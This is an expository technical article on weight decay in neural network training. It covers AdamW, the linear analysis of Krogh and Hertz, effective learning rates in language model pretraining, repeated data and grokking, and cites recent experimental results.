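Every step shrinks each weight by the fraction ηλ and then adds the usual update. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this fraction is 1 in 10,000, so a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 6,900 steps.

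Under Adam, adding a penalty to the loss differs from shrinking the weights directly. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and when the penalty is in the loss, that gradient includes λw. Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.1, and their typical gradients are 10 and 1. The penalty then shrinks the first weight by about 0.01η per step and the second by about 0.1η. AdamW, a version by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, keeps the penalty out of the gradient and subtracts ηλw separately, so both weights shrink by 0.1η. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as the usual default for language models. The distinction does not always matter, since *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar improvement from an ordinary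 penalty in a small GPT-2 model.

### The original argument

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, showed that decay has two effects in a linear model, the first of which concerns weights that the data do not determine.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and there is one training example, with input (1, 1) and label 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so their difference stays fixed. If training starts at (5, 1), it ends at (3, −1), which predicts 4 for the new input (1, −1), where the correct output is 0. With a very small weight decay, the difference shrinks toward zero and training ends close to (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm.

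If the true weights had been (3, −1), decay would have made this prediction worse. But the data contain no information about the difference between the weights. If positive and negative differences are equally likely, a difference of zero is the best guess on average.

The second effect, on noise, is the same trade-off as in ridge regression. Krogh and Hertz found that the best λ for any direction in weight space is s²/u², where s² is the noise variance and u is the true weight in that direction. This value does not depend on how much the training inputs vary in that direction. With s² = 0.2 and u = 1, the best λ is 0.2. In a direction where the inputs hardly vary (an eigenvalue of 0.01 in their notation), this λ cuts the expected squared error of the weight from 20 to 0.95.

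For non-linear networks, the argument holds only close to a solution. Many weight vectors may fit the data, and a small decay selects the shortest one nearby, but Krogh and Hertz could not prove that this is the best choice. They tested decay on NetTalk, a task of converting English spelling to sounds, by training a network with about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words. Decay clearly reduced the squared error on 1,000 new words, but it reduced the share of wrong sounds by less.

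### What happens without a penalty

In linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm interpolator even without weight decay. Each update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs. Only one exact solution lies in that span, and it has the smallest norm. In the example, gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (1, 1).

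Classification with the logistic loss behaves differently, because the loss is never exactly zero. Take a single weight w, an input of 1 and a label of +1, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Increasing w always lowers it. If training starts at w = 0 and takes very small steps, then after a training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate),

e^w + w = t + 1

The weight is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, so it grows like the logarithm of t. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weight norm of a linear classifier also grows without limit, roughly like ln t, whenever some linear classifier makes no training errors. They also proved that the direction of the weight vector converges to the one with the largest margin for its length. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins end up determining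 the direction.

The norm of such a classifier mostly reflects how long it has trained. In the one-weight example, training a thousand times longer doubles both the weight and the margin but doesn't change any predictions. As in the margin bounds, only the ratio of margin to weight is informative.

### Equal norms, different test errors

The weights of deep networks trained with the logistic loss or its multiclass version also tend to grow once the networks fit the training labels, and weight decay stops this growth. D'Angelo and colleagues asked whether weight decay improves the test error because it makes the norm of the weights smaller.

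They first trained 18-layer residual networks on between 10,000 and 5 million images from an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. Each network processed 5 million images in total, so the number of passes over the data ranged from 500 to one. With many passes, weight decay lowered the test error even though the networks still fitted every training label. With a single pass, there was no gap between training and test error to reduce, but decay still made training slightly faster.

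D'Angelo and colleagues also compared large and small learning rates at the same weight decay strength, lowering the learning rate to the same value at the end. The runs finished with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with a large learning rate had a lower test error. They conclude that the norm is inconsequential, but the experiment shows only that the final norm does not determine the test error by itself, not that it has no effect.

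D'Angelo and colleagues offer gradient noise as an alternative explanation. Each training step uses a small random batch, so its gradient differs from the average over the whole training set. Without decay, the weights can grow until the loss is almost zero, and the noise then vanishes. Decay combined with a large learning rate keeps the loss higher, so the noise persists. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In their experiments, this sensitivity fell as ηλ, the learning rate times the decay strength, rose, and combinations with the same product had similar test errors. On Tiny ImageNet, the best product was about 0.005.

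Capacity could still matter under this explanation. If a network's outputs change little when its weights change, the network tolerates more noise in its weights, and PAC-Bayes bounds are smaller for such networks. Decay may therefore limit how much the network learns from a particular sample, even if the norm itself is not the relevant quantity.

Gradient descent starts to oscillate when the steepest curvature of the loss reaches about 2/η. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that weight decay slowed the rise in curvature towards this limit on a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks it also damped the oscillations. In fully connected networks with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the curvature settled at about 80 instead of 100, but the training loss still did not fall smoothly.

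### Step size in language models

The effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the weight norm, η/|w|. Adam's steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the weights, so they turn a longer weight vector less. A sideways step of length 0.01 turns a vector of length 1 by 0.01 radians, but a vector of length 10 by only 0.001. Where a normalisation layer cancels the effect of the weights' length, only this change of direction affects the output. Without decay, the norm grows during training, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

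D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Training with weight decay of λ = 0.1 or 0.3 ended at a lower training loss than training without decay. They then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate at every step so that the effective learning rate matched that of a run with decay. The loss curves of the two runs also matched throughout.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how close such matches are. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word.) In a 124-million-parameter model, matching the effective learning rate reduced the average difference in loss between runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0 to 0.0048 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). Changing only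 the random seed gave larger differences, between 0.011 and 0.016. In 26 other comparisons, with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and prescribed norms, the difference was always below 0.005.

Liu and colleagues also made the norm follow that of a run with λ = 0.3 early in training and then grow faster towards the end. The final loss was lower than in the λ = 0.3 run, although the final weights were larger. The match depended on the model's normalisation. Removing the normalisation of the attention queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.002 to 0.005. Also fixing the adjustable scale factors in the remaining normalisation layers raised it to 0.018. Their claims concern only the loss, and two models with the same loss may still perform differently on other tasks.

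The timing of the benefit supports the same explanation. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied weight decay only at the start of training. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates to each weight matrix have an approximately fixed size. The table shows the final loss on new text.

| Parameters | No decay | Best constant decay tested | Decay in the first 10% only |
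|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 3.386 | 3.377 | 3.371 |
| 405 million | 3.054 | 3.046 | 3.029 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.675 | 2.674 | 2.651 |
| 3.4 billion | 2.483 | 2.484 | 2.472 |

In another run with 1.4 billion parameters, weight decay lasted for the first 44% of training. When it stopped, the weight norms were 12–16% of those in the run without decay, and the loss was 0.26 higher. The loss fell below that of the run without decay 73% of the way through training and finished 0.0275 lower. Decay that started at 60% of training and shrank the weights by the same factor made the final loss worse.

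One experiment separates the effect of small weights from that of large relative steps. Arefin and colleagues trained 162-million-parameter models with a variant of Hyperball, a method from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) that holds each weight matrix at a fixed Frobenius norm. They used the relative step sizes recorded in earlier runs with and without early decay. The steps from the run with decay gave a loss 0.022 to 0.023 lower than the steps from the run without it. In the original runs, the difference was 0.017. Since the norms were the same for both sets of steps, smaller weights cannot have caused the gain in the fixed-norm models directly.

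Larger relative steps are not always better, however, and Arefin and colleagues do not explain which sequence of step sizes is best. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that large steps speed up progress but add gradient noise, which hides the progress until the learning rate falls near the end of training. They call this a bias–variance trade-off, but their "variance" comes from random batches within one run, not from differences between training samples.

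Weight decay usually helps only a little in ordinary pretraining, and sometimes not at all. For a 130-million-parameter model, *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports a loss of 3.112 without decay and 3.096 with the best setting, λ = 0.2. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026), runs with decay ended at a higher training loss than runs without it, both for a GPT model trained on 1 billion tokens and for an image model trained for one pass.

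Decay also has a practical benefit that matching the effective learning rate does not reproduce. Engineers often store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format. D'Angelo and colleagues found that GPT-2 training in this format at a learning rate of 0.001 broke down late for all three random seeds without decay, but stayed stable with it. At full 32-bit precision, training was stable even without decay.

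### Why repeated data change the result

When training passes over the data only once, each batch contains examples the model has not yet trained on, so the batch's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test error. Training also uses each label only once, so the model has little opportunity to fit label noise. The final weights still depend on which examples were in the sample, so the variance is not zero, but there is little overfitting for weight decay to prevent.

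D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test loss in one-pass training, with or without weight decay. Han and colleagues found a gap in a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, and it shrank steadily as the decay strength λ rose. But a smaller gap does not guarantee a lower test loss. With 140 tokens per parameter, the loss on new text was 2.609 for λ = 0.1, 2.621 for λ = 0.3 and 2.706 for λ = 1. The models with stronger decay still did better on reasoning tasks after further training on those tasks, so the best λ depends on how the model will be used.

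Strong decay helps much more when data is repeated. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens in total, repeating smaller datasets more times to reach that total. The table gives the average score on 22 tasks, where higher is better.

| Passes over the data | Default decay | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
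| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens, repeated up to 16 times. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss on new text than one with 600 million. After they tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together, each larger model had a lower loss than the next smaller one. The best decay strength, λ, was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion.

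This is the pattern to expect if larger models overfit more and decay counteracts it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) varies the number of layers separately from the number of times the model runs through them. On repeated data, the best λ rose with the number of separate layers but hardly changed with the number of loops. Overfitting therefore seems to depend on how many weights the model stores rather than how much computation it does with them. But the relation to model size is not settled, because *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that repetition raised the best λ most in small models, up to 1.6 for one with 30 million parameters.

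Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimated the cost of repetition directly. In their simplest formula, it adds

P × (passes − 1) × parameters/(unique tokens)

to the loss. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%. In one-pass training, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens and the largest budget tested for them, it reduced perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 23.1 to 20.3, with the model size and number of passes chosen separately for each λ.

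Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate for both values of λ, so the stronger decay probably also changed the effective learning rate. Gradient noise may matter too. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches work better on repeated data and suggested that their noisier gradients reduce overfitting. These experiments show that strong decay reduces overfitting on repeated data, but not whether it does so by keeping the weights small or by changing the training updates.

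### Delayed generalisation

Sometimes a network fits all its training data early but performs well on new data only much later, an effect known as grokking. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark linked the delay to the weight norm. They argued that a network with large initial weights can quickly find a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly, and that weight decay then slowly reduces the norm to a range where the network generalises well.

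The linear example of Krogh and Hertz already behaves this way. Suppose training again starts at (5, 1), with λ = 0.001. The error on the training example shrinks like e^(−2t) and is negligible by t = 5. The difference between the weights shrinks only like e^(−0.001t), so the prediction for the new input (1, −1) takes until about t = 4,600 to fall from 4 to 0.04. Starting from (0, 0) removes the delay.

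It is less clear whether this explains grokking in general. In 2023 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a two-layer network without any weight decay. They attributed it to the network first training with nearly fixed features and later learning new ones. Grokking also seems to be rare in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that it appears mostly on small, artificial datasets, such as arithmetic tasks, and weakens as the dataset grows. They report that researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by making the initial weights much larger than usual. The *Omnigrok* results are therefore good evidence that badly scaled initial weights can delay generalisation, but weaker evidence about networks with ordinary initial weights.

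### Measuring the variance directly

To show that decay works by reducing variance, researchers would have to train the same model on many fresh samples and measure how much its predictions change. Krogh and Hertz drew new training words for every run, but reported only the error.

Kim and colleagues came closer with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. When an ensemble averages its models' log-probabilities and rescales them, the models' average language-modelling loss minus the ensemble's loss is exactly the average disagreement between them. This disagreement is the counterpart of variance under squared error. Kim and colleagues' fitted formulas give a loss of about 3.60 for a single model with 300 million parameters and 3.34 for an unlimited ensemble of such models, so disagreement accounts for about 0.26 of the single model's loss.

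Members of a large ensemble also worked best with less decay and more passes than a single model, and these settings lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27. This fits the variance explanation, since averaging already removes the differences between models and leaves less variance for decay to reduce. But all the models trained on the same 200 million tokens and differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data, so the experiment does not measure how much the predictions depend on the sample.

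A direct test would train several models at each of several values of λ, giving each model a separate sample of the same size. Suppose stronger decay lowered the average test loss by 0.10, while disagreement between the models fell by 0.12 and the loss of the combined model rose by 0.02. Lower variance would then account for the whole improvement. A second set of runs could use less decay but match the effective learning rate of the first. If the variance fell just as much, the cause would be the training steps and not the smaller weights.
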